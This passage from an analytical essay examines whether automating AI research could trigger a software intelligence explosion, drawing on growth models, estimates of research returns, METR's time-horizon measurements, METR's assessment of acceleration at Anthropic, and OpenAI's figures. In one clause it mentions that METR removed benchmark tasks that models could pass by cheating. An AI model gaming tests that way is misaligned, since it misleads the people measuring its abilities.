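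g = g₀ / (1 − (λ − β)g₀t).

If software efficiency triples every year, as in Epoch's data, g₀ is the natural logarithm of 3, or about 1.10. The table gives the total improvement in efficiency after AI takes over the research, assuming progress starts at that pace.

| Years | λ − β = +0.2 | λ − β = 0 | λ − β = −0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.5-fold | 3-fold | 2.7-fold |
| 2 | 18-fold | 9-fold | 6.2-fold |
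| 3 | 217-fold | 27-fold | 13-fold |
| 4 | 38,000-fold | 81-fold | 23-fold |

The three cases would be hard to tell apart after a year, but they differ widely by the fourth. In the accelerating case, the formula gives infinite efficiency after 1/(0.2 × 1.10) years, or about four years and seven months. In the slowing case, efficiency is growing only about 1.8-fold a year by the end of the fourth year, and the pace keeps falling.

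The infinite value cannot be literal, because a fixed set of chips performs a finite number of operations a second and no algorithm can train a useful model with less than one operation. Chalmers made the same point about an older argument, in which computers design their own successors and each doubling of speed halves the time to the next doubling. Intervals of two years, one year, six months and so on add up to four years, after which speed would be infinite. Finite energy makes that impossible.

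The equation fails well before the efficiency it predicts becomes infinite. In the accelerating case, efficiency doubles every three months by the ninth month of the third year, but training a large model can take months, and researchers cannot use a new model to improve the next one until its training finishes. The simple equation leaves out this wait, so *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) adds a delay between an improvement in capability and the resulting rise in research productivity.

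A finite target is more informative. Improving efficiency a millionfold would take 4.3 years with λ − β at +0.2, 12.6 years at zero and 68 years at −0.2. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* cites an estimate by the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt that a millionfold gain might turn 30,000 expert-level AI researchers into 30 million much more capable ones, each thinking four times as fast.

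The starting speed also matters. If full automation immediately made progress five times faster, the accelerating case would reach infinity, an impossible result, in eleven months. Even in the slowing case, efficiency would rise about 41-fold in the first year, as much as in 3.4 years of software progress at the old rate, and progress would remain faster than before automation for more than three and a half years. So even a loop too weak to sustain itself could cause a burst of progress that would be hard to distinguish from an explosion while it lasted.

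### Estimates of λ and β

The ratio λ/β determines whether progress accelerates, and the difference λ − β determines how fast. Researchers mostly estimate the ratio because doing so requires less data. When research effort and efficiency both grow exponentially, λ/β equals the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of effort.

Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, tried several statistical methods on software. Their best data came from Stockfish, an open-source chess program whose developers record its playing strength and the number of tests they run. Between 2013 and 2024, its efficiency grew about 55 per cent a year and testing about 23 per cent, a ratio of 2.4. A more careful method, which allows for random jumps such as the one in 2020 when developers added a neural network, gives 0.83 with a standard error of 0.15. That estimate is below the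 threshold of 1, but too uncertain to rule out values above it.

For four other fields they had only a long-run rate of improvement and a count of people publishing papers:

| Field | Median estimate of λ/β | 90 per cent range |
|---|---|---|
| Computer vision | 1.44 | 0.82 to 2.42 |
| Reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error) | 1.58 | 0.46 to 3.67 |
| SAT solvers (programs that check whether logical conditions can all hold) | 3.54 | 1.28 to 6.90 |
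| Linear programming (optimisation under linear constraints) | 1.08 | 0.25 to 3.10 |

All four medians are above 1, but only the range for SAT solvers excludes values below 1. Erdil and colleagues also warn that they have only one observation per field, so they cannot check whether the equation fits. A count of authors may be a poor measure of research effort, and it leaves out the growing amount of computation behind each paper. If that computation caused part of the progress, the true ratio is lower.

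The separate estimates show how much the difference between the exponents matters. The medians for λ and β are 1.41 and 0.985 for computer vision, and 0.39 and 0.48 for chess. If AI software behaved like computer vision, the growth model would reach a millionfold improvement in about two years. If it behaved like chess, the same improvement would take about 24 years.

Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, concluded from this kind of evidence that the feedback loop could overcome diminishing returns. Davidson and Tom Houlden then estimated the size of the effect in Forethought's *How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?* (2025). They gave about a 60 per cent chance that an explosion in software alone would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one year, and about a 20 per cent chance that it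 would compress more than ten. A year of progress here means a year at the recent pace, including gains from both chips and software.

Besides the returns to research, Davidson and Houlden had to estimate the initial speed-up from automation, the distance to the limits of software and the loss from having many researchers work in parallel. They called the model "extremely basic" and put little faith in its specific numbers. A commenter on the LessWrong version still worried that the formal presentation would make crude guesses look like evidence. The worry is reasonable, since nobody has observed an AI system near the limits of software or a laboratory without human researchers. The probabilities are best read as Davidson and Houlden's judgement, which the model checks for consistency.

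### A calibration from 2026

A group of nine economists asked whether the loop is already strong enough to sustain itself. Tom Cunningham, who led the work, is at METR, an organisation that measures the capabilities of AI systems. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, defined self-sustaining acceleration as a state in which AI alone is enough to speed up AI progress, without more human researchers or chips. It requires

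(λ/β) × (response of research effort to capability) × (response of capability to efficiency) > 1.

Each response is an elasticity, the percentage change in one quantity for a 1 per cent change in another. The simple growth model assumes that the two elasticities multiply to 1, so that R is proportional to A. Cunningham and colleagues tried to measure the two elasticities.

They estimated that software efficiency and research effort had both grown about threefold a year, which makes λ/β about 1. They measured capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which puts AI models on a single scale based on many tests. Tripling software efficiency adds about seven points to a model's score. With these figures, acceleration sustains itself if each extra point raises research productivity by at least 15 per cent.

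To see how close the industry is to the threshold, Cunningham and colleagues compared two of Anthropic's models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet from February 2025 and Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. They assumed that the earlier model had roughly no effect on productivity. More recently, Anthropic's staff had reported that AI made them about four times as productive. A fourfold increase over 16 points is about 9 per cent a point, which is probably too high because people tend to overestimate how much AI helps them. Reaching the threshold would have taken roughly a tenfold increase.

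In the growth model, a return of 9 per cent means that research effort grows only as about A^0.56. But this describes a period when people still did much of the research. Cunningham and colleagues expect the return to increase as AI takes over more of the research, and they do not rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future. Two of them called the calibration "very loose" in a note published by METR (2026).

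The threshold changes a lot if the estimate of λ/β is wrong. Cunningham and colleagues also cite an estimate that software efficiency grows tenfold a year. With the same growth in research effort, λ/β would be about 2.1 and the threshold would fall to 7 per cent, below the 9 per cent they calculated. But they obtained λ/β by dividing two growth rates, the shortcut that overestimated it almost threefold for chess. An error of that size would raise the threshold to about 45 per cent. The calibration helps show what laboratories should measure, but it cannot yet establish which side of the threshold they are on.

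### When ideas get harder to find

Critics of the explosion argument often start with evidence from ordinary research. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), Nicholas Bloom and colleagues found that steady progress required ever more research effort in fields from agriculture to semiconductors. Across the United States economy, research effort grew 5.15 per cent a year from 1948 to 2014, while productivity grew only 1.41 per cent. Their central estimate of λ/β, assuming λ is 1, is 0.32. If AI software had the same exponents, even fully automated research would improve it less than fivefold in ten years.

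The philosopher David Thorstad argued against Good and Chalmers in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis*. He argued that the hypothesis requires rapid growth to continue over many rounds of improvement, but research in most fields becomes less productive as it advances.

The usual reply is that better AI software supplies more AI research, whereas ordinary research does not create its own researchers. Better wheat, for example, does not produce more agronomists. This difference justifies the feedback from A to R in the growth model, but the objection remains because β already includes the growing difficulty of research. With λ/β at 0.32, progress slows despite the feedback. The reply succeeds only if AI software resembles computer vision more than it resembles the whole economy.

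The economic data are also weaker than they look. Erdil and colleagues reanalysed them and could not reject the hypothesis that research effort had no effect on productivity. Effort and productivity both rose so steadily that 66 years of data provided only about as much information as three observations for telling λ and β apart. This casts doubt on the precise figure of 0.32 but isn't evidence for a higher one.

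Thorstad's point about duration is harder to answer. A millionfold improvement in efficiency is about 20 doublings. The software data in the table above cover roughly 13 doublings in computer vision, 10 in SAT solvers, 4 in reinforcement learning and 3 in linear programming. Even if λ exceeded β throughout those periods, the easy ideas could run out later. Cunningham and colleagues likewise warn that acceleration at one time does not imply acceleration forever.

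He also argued that exponential improvements in hardware and software often produce only steady gains in what machines can do. Stockfish fits this pattern, since each doubling of efficiency adds about 99 points to its chess rating, by its developers' conversion, however strong it already is. But progress can still accelerate if the doublings come faster. In the growth model with λ − β at +0.2, the Epoch index would rise by about 8 points in the first year and 34 in the fourth.

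### Scarce compute for experiments

An automated laboratory would have to divide its chips between running experiments and running the AI researchers. Eth and Davidson identified two related obstacles: improving algorithms often takes expensive experiments, and training a new system from scratch takes months. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that in 2024 OpenAI used 10 per cent of its research compute for the final training of its models and the rest for experiments.

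The effect depends on how well research labour can replace experiments. Suppose research effort is the square root of the product of labour and experimental compute. If AI labour grows in proportion to A while compute stays fixed, effort grows only as the square root of A, and λ/β has to exceed 2 for progress to speed up. Of the five software fields that Erdil and colleagues studied, only SAT solvers have a central estimate above 2. If every extra researcher needed a fixed amount of compute, extra labour would add nothing once all the compute was in use.

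Nobody knows which assumption is closer to the truth. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu, two of Cunningham's co-authors, tried to find out from changes in the relative prices of researchers and compute, but their results were inconclusive. Eth and Davidson thought a runaway loop could happen anyway, because a laboratory short of chips might be able to run smaller experiments, choose them more carefully, or improve an existing model instead of starting again.

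Some algorithms work much better at large scale, which limits what small experiments can show. Cunningham and colleagues cite evidence that algorithmic efficiency has improved about 2.5-fold a year for the largest models but only 1.5-fold for small ones. If the best ideas need ever larger training runs, the gains from better software will end when the supply of chips stops growing. As a less pessimistic explanation, they suggest that researchers may have concentrated on methods for large models because compute was growing fast, and that an AI system limited to a fixed number of chips would look for different methods.

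In practice the number of chips is not fixed. According to World Commerce Review's *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, the total stock of AI compute has doubled every seven months since 2022. More capable AI also earns more money, which pays for more chips. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, in *Three types of intelligence explosion*, therefore treat the software loop as the classic case, alongside loops that involve the design and production of chips. These other loops could keep progress accelerating when software alone could not. But they depend on factories, power stations and public consent, which change more slowly than software. In the United States, local opposition led developers to cancel at least 20 data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

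### Steps that AI cannot yet do

When AI automates most of a job, the work left to people limits how much faster the job can be done. If AI does 90 per cent of the work in a research project and people take as long as before to do the remaining 10 per cent, the project can be at most ten times faster, however fast the AI is. If people do only 1 per cent, the limit rises to a hundredfold.

Similar limits apply to algorithms. Cunningham and colleagues consider a system with two necessary processes that use equal amounts of computation, only one of which AI can improve. If AI cuts that process's computation a thousandfold, the system becomes only about twice as efficient. Some components also have little room for improvement. For example, a program that already uses half of a chip's capacity can at most double its speed. Progress would then accelerate while AI finds the improvements within its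 reach and stall afterward, producing a growth spurt.

METR researchers saw such a stall on a small scale when they had AI agents try to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model that programmers compete to train as fast as possible. The agents found some improvements cheaply, but their progress levelled off after they had spent a few thousand dollars in a run. People paid roughly $2,500 for each 1 per cent of speed-up, and their returns fell much more slowly. However, the experiment covered only one task, and the agents' progress curve came from a single run. A better model or a different way of organising the agents might find more improvements.

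Those who expect an explosion can reply that the limit lasts only while some step still needs people. Automating each step raises the limit, and automating the last one removes it. The important date for a forecast is therefore when AI can do the last necessary part of AI research. Many researchers think this will be "taste", the ability to choose which ideas are worth pursuing.

Research taste has much in common with strategic judgement. The head of an AI laboratory has to divide scarce compute among projects that may not produce results for a year, while competitors make their own choices. If strategic judgement is among the last abilities that machines acquire, it would have to come from ordinary progress before an intelligence explosion could begin, because recursive self-improvement requires machines that can already direct AI research without people.

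The most direct evidence on research decisions favours AI, though it comes from an AI developer. In April 2026, Anthropic reported that its model Claude Mythos Preview made better research decisions than people 64 per cent of the time, while models from 2025 did so half the time. Choosing the next step in an existing project is easier to score than deciding what a laboratory should work on for the next two years.

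### Intelligence and its surroundings

The AI researcher François Chollet rejected Good's starting point in a 2017 essay, *The Implausibility of Intelligence Explosion*. He argued that intelligence depends on a body, an environment and a culture, and isn't a quantity inside a brain that its owner can apply to any problem. A human brain in an octopus's body would probably not cope well, and a modern person's abilities come largely from language, books, tools and other people. In his view, improving the brain alone would soon stop helping, because its surroundings would limit what it could do.

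Chollet also argued that no single person has ever designed something more intelligent than a human, and that if it happens, it will be the work of a civilisation over many generations. Scientists already improve their own tools and are far more numerous than they used to be, yet he thought scientific progress had been roughly linear.

This is a good argument against the idea that a lone machine could reach superintelligence just by thinking, cut off from the world. It is weaker against the systems that companies are building, which learn from much of what people have written and use existing software. A company can also run many thousands of copies that share their results, and such a group resembles a research community more than a single brain. AI research is done mostly on computers, so the group can change a program, run it and see the result without waiting for a physical experiment.

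Chollet's objection has more force for abilities that depend on the outside world. Chalmers had already distinguished between abilities in a version of his argument that does not rely on a general measure of intelligence. It needs one ability that amplifies itself, such as programming, and other abilities that increase along with it. He thought a rise in intelligence might go with better calculation more reliably than with wisdom, and he left open whether it would also improve the ability to wage war or make peace.

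Cunningham and colleagues use equations to draw a similar distinction between the narrow capabilities that improve algorithms and the broad ones that are useful in the rest of the economy. Narrow capabilities can accelerate by themselves, because AI needs only those to build better AI. Broad capabilities accelerate with them only if better algorithms keep improving them fast enough, which may not happen where data are scarce. They expect the fastest progress in tasks that a computer can check, such as programming, games and mathematics, and slower progress in messier fields.

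Much of strategic judgement belongs to those messier fields. An AI system might still become a better strategist by learning more from each historical case. Chalmers thought that even a machine that had improved only narrowly might become better at designing other machines with the abilities it lacked. Designing a better strategist this way would require a way to tell good strategists from bad ones during training, which faster research on algorithms does not provide.

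## Measured progress in task length and in the speed of AI research

The growth model depends on how much AI speeds up the research that produces better AI. Until recently, people outside the laboratories had almost no way to observe this. METR now offers two kinds of evidence. It tracks the length of tasks that AI systems can finish on their own. In November 2026, it also estimated how much faster Anthropic's models are improving than before and how much of that increase comes from AI.

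### How METR computes a time horizon

A time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that a model can complete at a stated success rate, usually 50 per cent. METR introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). As Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explains, AI models soon get nearly everything right on any one test, and scores on a harder replacement can't be compared with the old ones, so nobody could draw a trend line over many years. The time horizon was meant to solve this by using human working time to put easy and hard tasks on one scale.

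METR began by combining three sets of tasks, mostly from software work. The easiest were 66 single steps that take a person between one and thirty seconds. The hardest included research-engineering problems on which most experts make some progress if they have eight hours. METR estimates how long each task takes a skilled person, runs a model on all of them, and fits a curve to the successes and failures. If h is the 50 per cent horizon and t is the time a task takes a person, the curve is

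P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b),

where b measures how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the probability is one half. The 80 per cent horizon is h divided by 4^(1/b), so it is always shorter, and how much shorter depends on b.

The horizon can be much shorter when higher reliability is required. On METR's original tasks, Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model from late 2025, had a 50 per cent horizon of 4 hours and 49 minutes but an 80 per cent horizon of only 27 minutes, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. Those two figures make b about 0.58. On the same curve, the model would be 95 per cent reliable only on tasks of under two minutes and 99 per cent reliable only on tasks of about seven seconds. The 99 per cent figure is unreliable, because two faulty tasks in a hundred would keep even a perfect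 system below that level. But a company that wants to leave work unchecked needs more than 50 per cent reliability, so the 50 per cent horizon greatly overstates the length of the tasks it could give the model.

Defenders of the 50 per cent bar usually argue that forecasters care mostly about the trend. This argument holds only if b stays the same from one model to the next, so that every horizon doubles at the same pace and a stricter bar delays each milestone by a fixed time. For Opus 4.5, the gap between the 50 and 80 per cent horizons is 3.4 doublings, which is a delay of about 14 months if horizons double every four months, or 24 if they double every seven. But b seems to have changed with this model, since its 80 per cent horizon of 27 minutes was about the same as those of older models.

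### Sixteen hours, and how fast it doubled

In January 2026, METR (2026) released Time Horizon 1.1, a larger set of tasks. The new set has 31 tasks that take people eight hours or more, up from 14. METR also re-estimated the horizons of 14 models, and repaired or removed tasks that had confusing instructions, were scored wrongly, or could be passed by cheating.

Even the larger set soon proved too easy. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reports that an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview reached a 50 per cent horizon of "at least 16 hours", with a 95 per cent interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. METR described this as the upper end of what it could measure without new tasks. Only 5 of its 228 tasks take people that long, so one more success among them raises the pass rate for that group by 20 percentage points.

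Claims about longer horizons are mostly inferences from other tests. Ramez Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* describes a rule of thumb that a five-point gain on the Epoch Capabilities Index goes with a doubling of the 80 per cent horizon. Benjamin Todd, a founder of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, used Anthropic's version of that index to estimate that the best available models can complete tasks of 30 to 40 hours. His estimate assumes that a relationship observed on shorter tasks also holds for longer ones, but METR has almost no tasks of that length with which to check it.

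Estimates of the pace also differ. METR's 2025 paper found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months for six years, a 3.3-fold increase each year. METR noted that the doubling time might have shortened to between three and five months in 2024, but it had data from only six models. After the January update, *METR Time Horizons* put the recent rate at tenfold a year, or one doubling every 3.6 months. Its author expected the pace to drop again in 2026 or 2027, arguing that part of the recent rise came from companies moving compute into reinforcement learning, and that they can't keep increasing its share once it takes up much of their budget.

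The seven-month doubling time for task length comes from a long series of data that may be out of date. The estimate of about four months reflects recent progress, which may be a temporary spurt.

### From sixteen hours to a working year

A working month is about 167 hours and a working year about 2,000. Counted from March 2026, with a horizon of 16 hours, the two doubling times give these dates:

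| Horizon | Doublings needed | Doubling every four months | Doubling every seven months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 167 hours | 3.4 | 14 months (spring 2027) | 24 months (early 2028) |
| 2,000 hours | 7.0 | 28 months (summer 2028) | 49 months (spring 2030) |

Uncertainty about the starting point shifts the dates by a year at most. Every date would be four to six months later if the true horizon was 8.5 hours, and seven to twelve months earlier if it was 55. Errors in the human completion times could shift the dates more. METR timed generally skilled programmers, and Naam reports an estimate that an expert in the relevant field might be as much as ten times faster. Measured in expert hours, the horizon would then be 1.6 hours instead of 16, and each date would be another 13 months later at the fast pace or 23 at the slow one.

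The table is also based on the assumptions that the trend continues at a constant rate and that a year-long task is just a longer version of a day-long one. The trend could easily slow if growth in compute slows for the reasons given earlier, or speed up if AI accelerates the research that lengthens the horizon. METR's tasks are also self-contained, with a goal set in advance and a result that a program can usually check. People who work on something for a year spend much of that time agreeing on the goal with others and changing it when circumstances change.

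A 2,000-hour horizon would therefore be evidence that a system could carry out a very large project that somebody else had specified, but much weaker evidence that it could choose the project. Second Thoughts argued in 2025 that people had misread METR's trend as a forecast that AI would be able to replace most workers within five years. It argued that the trend provided little evidence for that forecast and even counted against the most aggressive predictions.

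### METR inside Anthropic

A time horizon measures what AI can do, but not whether that ability has sped up AI research. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR's researchers examined Anthropic's internal data to find out whether the company's models were improving faster than before, how much of any acceleration was due to AI, and whether some bottleneck would soon stop it. They published the *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) on 5 November.

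Anthropic gave them far more access than outsiders normally get. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes METR's summary of the material at length. It included:

- test scores for internal models, with sample tasks and answers;
- the history of improvements in algorithms, data efficiency and the use of chips;
- training compute, staff numbers and spending on AI agents;
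- staff surveys, and counts of the code that people had merged;
- about 15 interviews with key staff, which excluded the most sensitive topics.

In a few cases, Anthropic withheld information that it considered too sensitive to share even with METR. METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for such work, though AI companies give it free access to their models, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

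The main published measurement uses Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Based on this and other evidence, some of which it could not publish, METR judges that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. It would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3.

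Unreleased models account for some of the measured increase. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic finished training three of them, codenamed Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, between July and October. Adding the newer internal models raised the estimate from the 1.7 that Anthropic had published with its Haiku 5.5 model to 1.9. Someone looking only at released models could still argue that Anthropic made one large jump with Mythos and otherwise carried on as before.

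METR is confident that training compute did not cause the acceleration, because Anthropic had not started scaling it up faster. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's rough guess, which METR calls very uncertain, that the use of AI now causes about 80 per cent of the acceleration. If progress runs at twice the old rate, this guess implies that it would run at about 1.2 times the old rate without AI, so AI multiplies the pace by about 1.7.

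Most of the reasoning behind the 80 per cent figure is secret, and the published part relies on timing and on what staff said. Luisa Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, explains that progress sped up around October 2025, when Claude became good enough to write code for hours without help. Hiring, new data or a research breakthrough may have contributed at first, but METR doubts that they explain why the faster pace has lasted. Researchers also told METR that they could now have Claude try many ideas quickly and keep whichever worked. They still described AI mostly as an assistant, with some early signs of it doing research on its own.

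This evidence fits METR's explanation but can't establish it. Better coding agents and faster progress could both come from something else, such as a better training method that Anthropic introduced in 2025. METR had data that might distinguish between these explanations, but Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. Their agreement allowed METR to disclose the redactions and which findings depended on them. METR added that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations and that researchers at both organizations were unsure how to read it.

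Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions in a statement printed in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He argued that the details were commercially sensitive and would show other companies how to go faster, and he accepted that redacting them makes METR's work harder to check. Both points are fair, but the redactions mean that the most important number in the assessment rests on the judgement of a few people who have seen data that nobody else can examine.

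METR saw no sign that algorithms, data, training compute or compute for experiments would seriously obstruct progress in the next 12 months. It was not confident about this, because new information had changed its understanding of the bottlenecks several times.

### How solid is the doubling?

METR repeated the analysis with different statistical methods, with different tests, and without some of the models. According to Rodriguez, nearly every version still showed progress at about twice the old rate. But the philosopher Toby Ord attributes part of the rise in the same scores to a single jump in ability, because Mythos came from a much larger training run and larger runs tend to produce such jumps. If the analysis allows for that jump, the remaining trend is only about 1.4 times as steep as before.

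Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, replied that METR based its conclusion mainly on other evidence, and that the scores were only the part Anthropic allowed it to publish. This may well be true, but it also means that Ord has answered all the evidence he could see, and that a reader without access to the rest has no good reason to prefer 1.9 to 1.4.

The acceleration also looks smaller when Anthropic's models are compared with other developers' models and not only with its own earlier ones. METR suggested that Anthropic might have been catching up with its rivals or might have tuned its models less closely to the tests. Catching up is easier than leading, because a company that is behind can learn from what has worked elsewhere. If catching up explains much of the acceleration, the pace should fall now that Anthropic is at the front. The economist Karthik Tadepalli checked the result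 against public data, expecting to cast doubt on it, but was convinced.

Naam reports that two other economists, Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, found that faster growth in spending and other inputs seems to explain much of the acceleration. Their result doesn't directly contradict METR's, because METR ruled out only training compute as an explanation, and laboratories can also spend more on staff, data and experiments. Imas and Garicano left open how much of the gain came from AI.

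METR also warns that the index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate the improvement in other work, and that progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make any later period look fast. The index can also miss real gains. The rise in Anthropic's scores on mathematics tests has not sped up much, although AI systems have recently begun to solve problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades.

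Anthropic's account of the acceleration changed during the autumn. Its public risk report in August put the figure at "less than a factor of 2". METR calculated 1.97 from the company's private figures and said that the public version understated what was happening. Anthropic's safety policy requires stronger safeguards once AI has doubled the pace of progress. According to Rodriguez, a later stock-market filing states that Anthropic has crossed this threshold, a judgement based partly on the models it expects to have next. McCandlish promised a fuller analysis from the company "in the coming weeks".

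### Cotra's reading

Ajeya Cotra, whose biological anchors forecast predicted too late a date, now works at METR. She took no part in the assessment and did not see the unredacted version. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) argues in three steps that if AI has doubled the overall pace of progress, it must have made the researchers much more than twice as fast.

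Progress comes from training compute and better software, and only software improvement has accelerated. If each used to contribute half of the progress, software must now contribute three times as much as before for the overall rate of progress to double. If software used to contribute two thirds, it must now contribute two and a half times as much. Cotra settles on a range of two to three times.

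Next, Cotra assumes that research labour and experiments matter equally, so software progress rises only with the square root of labour, as in the earlier example of scarce compute. Making it two to three times faster therefore takes four to nine times as much labour.

Finally, faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner. After a year of it, researchers need even more help just to keep up the new pace. Cotra therefore guesses that AI now multiplies their labour by about ten, as if they lived through ten days for every day that passes outside.

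The estimate depends mostly on the square in the second step. A threefold speed-up in software needs about 5 times the labour if labour matters twice as much as experiments, and 27 times if it matters half as much. The estimate also depends on the starting number. Replacing 2 with Ord's 1.4, and splitting growth equally between compute and software, gives a speed-up of 1.8-fold in software and about threefold in labour, before any allowance for harder ideas. Anthropic's staff report a gain of about twelvefold, which Cotra finds encouraging for her estimate, but METR puts very little weight on those reports.

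According to the subtitle of her essay, if acceleration compounds, "the naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year". The published scores show a trend line that became steeper in October 2025 but stayed straight. At a constant two years of old-pace progress per year, a decade of such progress takes five years. If the pace also doubles every year, it takes about two years and two months. METR thinks the speed-up may already be increasing, but a single year of scores can't reliably distinguish the two cases. Several forecasters nevertheless brought their dates forward after the assessment.

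### OpenAI's figures

On 18 November 2026, OpenAI released its own measurements in *Research acceleration*, an update to a September post. Its coding agents now complete 46 per cent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March. For four-to-eight-hour tasks, the rate rose from 13 to 35 per cent. The tasks are real assignments from OpenAI's researchers, so the results offer a check on METR's time horizons.

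Suppose the two groups of tasks would take a person 2.8 and 5.7 hours, the middle of each range on a doubling scale. METR's curve then gives:

| | 50 per cent horizon | 80 per cent horizon |
|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | about 50 minutes | about 13 minutes |
| October 2026 | about 2 hours 15 minutes | about 16 minutes |

The 50 per cent horizon doubled about every five months, in line with METR's trend, though from a much lower level. The 80 per cent horizon hardly grew. This is a rough calculation from two points per curve, and the 80 per cent horizon lies well outside the range of tasks used to estimate it. OpenAI also warns that researchers may have changed which tasks they delegate. The figures understate progress if researchers hand over harder tasks as the agents improve, and overstate it if they have learned to pick tasks that suit the agents.

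Agents' success depends heavily on the kind of work. They complete 79 per cent of tasks to monitor a training run and 35 per cent of those to launch one, but only 25 per cent of those to write the software that serves models to users. For broader categories, TechRadar's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* reports success rates of 69 per cent for communication, 58 per cent for analysis and 43 per cent for building research infrastructure. The earlier argument about bottlenecks suggests that the weakest necessary step may limit the overall speed of research more than the average success rate does.

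OpenAI also tracks a measure similar to the one METR used at Anthropic, but its rate of improvement has increased only slightly. The Russian technology site iXBT reported in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) that OpenAI's internal version of the Epoch index has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025. That is about 17 per cent faster than Epoch's own estimate of 14 points a year since late 2024. The rate of improvement in Anthropic's scores rose by 90 per cent.

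The two results are not quite comparable. METR compared Anthropic's recent progress with its slower progress earlier, while OpenAI's figure is set against another organisation's estimate for an overlapping period. Still, the contrast makes it more likely that part of Anthropic's gain came from catching up. If AI assistance doubled progress wherever researchers used it heavily, OpenAI's figure should be higher than 17 per cent, because its researchers use it very heavily. By October a typical researcher's agents worked a total of 5.7 eight-hour days each day, eleven times as much as in May, and the median researcher used $2,400 of computation a day at list prices.

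Delay may explain some of the gap, since research done with agents in October will improve models that OpenAI finishes months later. Another possibility is that most of this extra work is worth little. In September OpenAI reported 3.1 agent workdays for every eight hours of human labour, but eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* pointed out that the company had not shown a matching increase in scientific output. More than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks needed at least one human intervention. Experiments per researcher reached a record in August, but OpenAI also had more compute by then.

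People also still supply most of the ideas. OpenAI's specialists in safety and in post-training, the stage that adapts a trained model for use, credited people with every main idea behind its latest models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra. Some staff in pretraining, the first and largest stage, said they had developed ideas with the company's coding agent, Codex, and one credited it with important insights. The staff thought they were still better than AI at choosing promising directions, although one doubted that this would last long. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) reported in September that researchers rarely gave agents high-level planning tasks.

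The situation at Anthropic looks similar. By August, Claude was doing about a quarter of the company's research work from start to finish under human supervision, up from almost none earlier in the year. At both companies, AI now carries out a good deal of the research but decides much less of what to research.

Another measure, from OpenAI, does show a sharp acceleration. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, chief scientist Jakub Pachocki proposed that laboratories compare models by perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts the next piece of unseen text. On OpenAI's main test set, the logarithm of perplexity was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4, and has now fallen below 0.8. The fall became much steeper in 2026. OpenAI attributes this mainly to long-term research and investment in compute, and only partly to automation, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI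 Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*.

OpenAI credits AI with a smaller role in the company's acceleration than METR does in Anthropic's. Perplexity also has weaknesses as a measure. Mowshowitz notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that it covers only pretraining and barely changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, although OpenAI's models became far more capable in that time through other kinds of training. Ord suspects that the shape of the perplexity curve may be an artefact of how OpenAI measured it.

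### What staff say about their own productivity

Anthropic's staff estimated a twelvefold gain for users of the company's best internal model, double what they had reported a few months earlier with Mythos 5. The estimate came from informal polls on Slack, the company's chat system. METR gave the polls little weight because people put little effort into their answers, and because one person's gain is not the same as a gain for the whole company.

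In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed a staff survey that Anthropic had used in a risk report and concluded that it provided little evidence, because the sample was small and the questions were coarse and poorly framed. METR's earlier research had also shown how hard it is to get accurate answers to such questions. People may judge by how fast the work felt and forget the time they spent correcting it, or count work they would never have bothered to do by hand.

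Records of what people produced are harder to exaggerate. Anthropic reported that in the second quarter of 2026 its contributors merged eight times as much code a day as in 2021 to 2024. Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, calculated what this implies for a researcher's total output. In every standard economic model he tried, coding agents alone more than doubled that output (Kwa, 2026). But he assumed that each line of code is as useful and concise as before, and AI models often write more lines than a task needs. Others at METR disagree with him, and only Claude had checked the mathematics.

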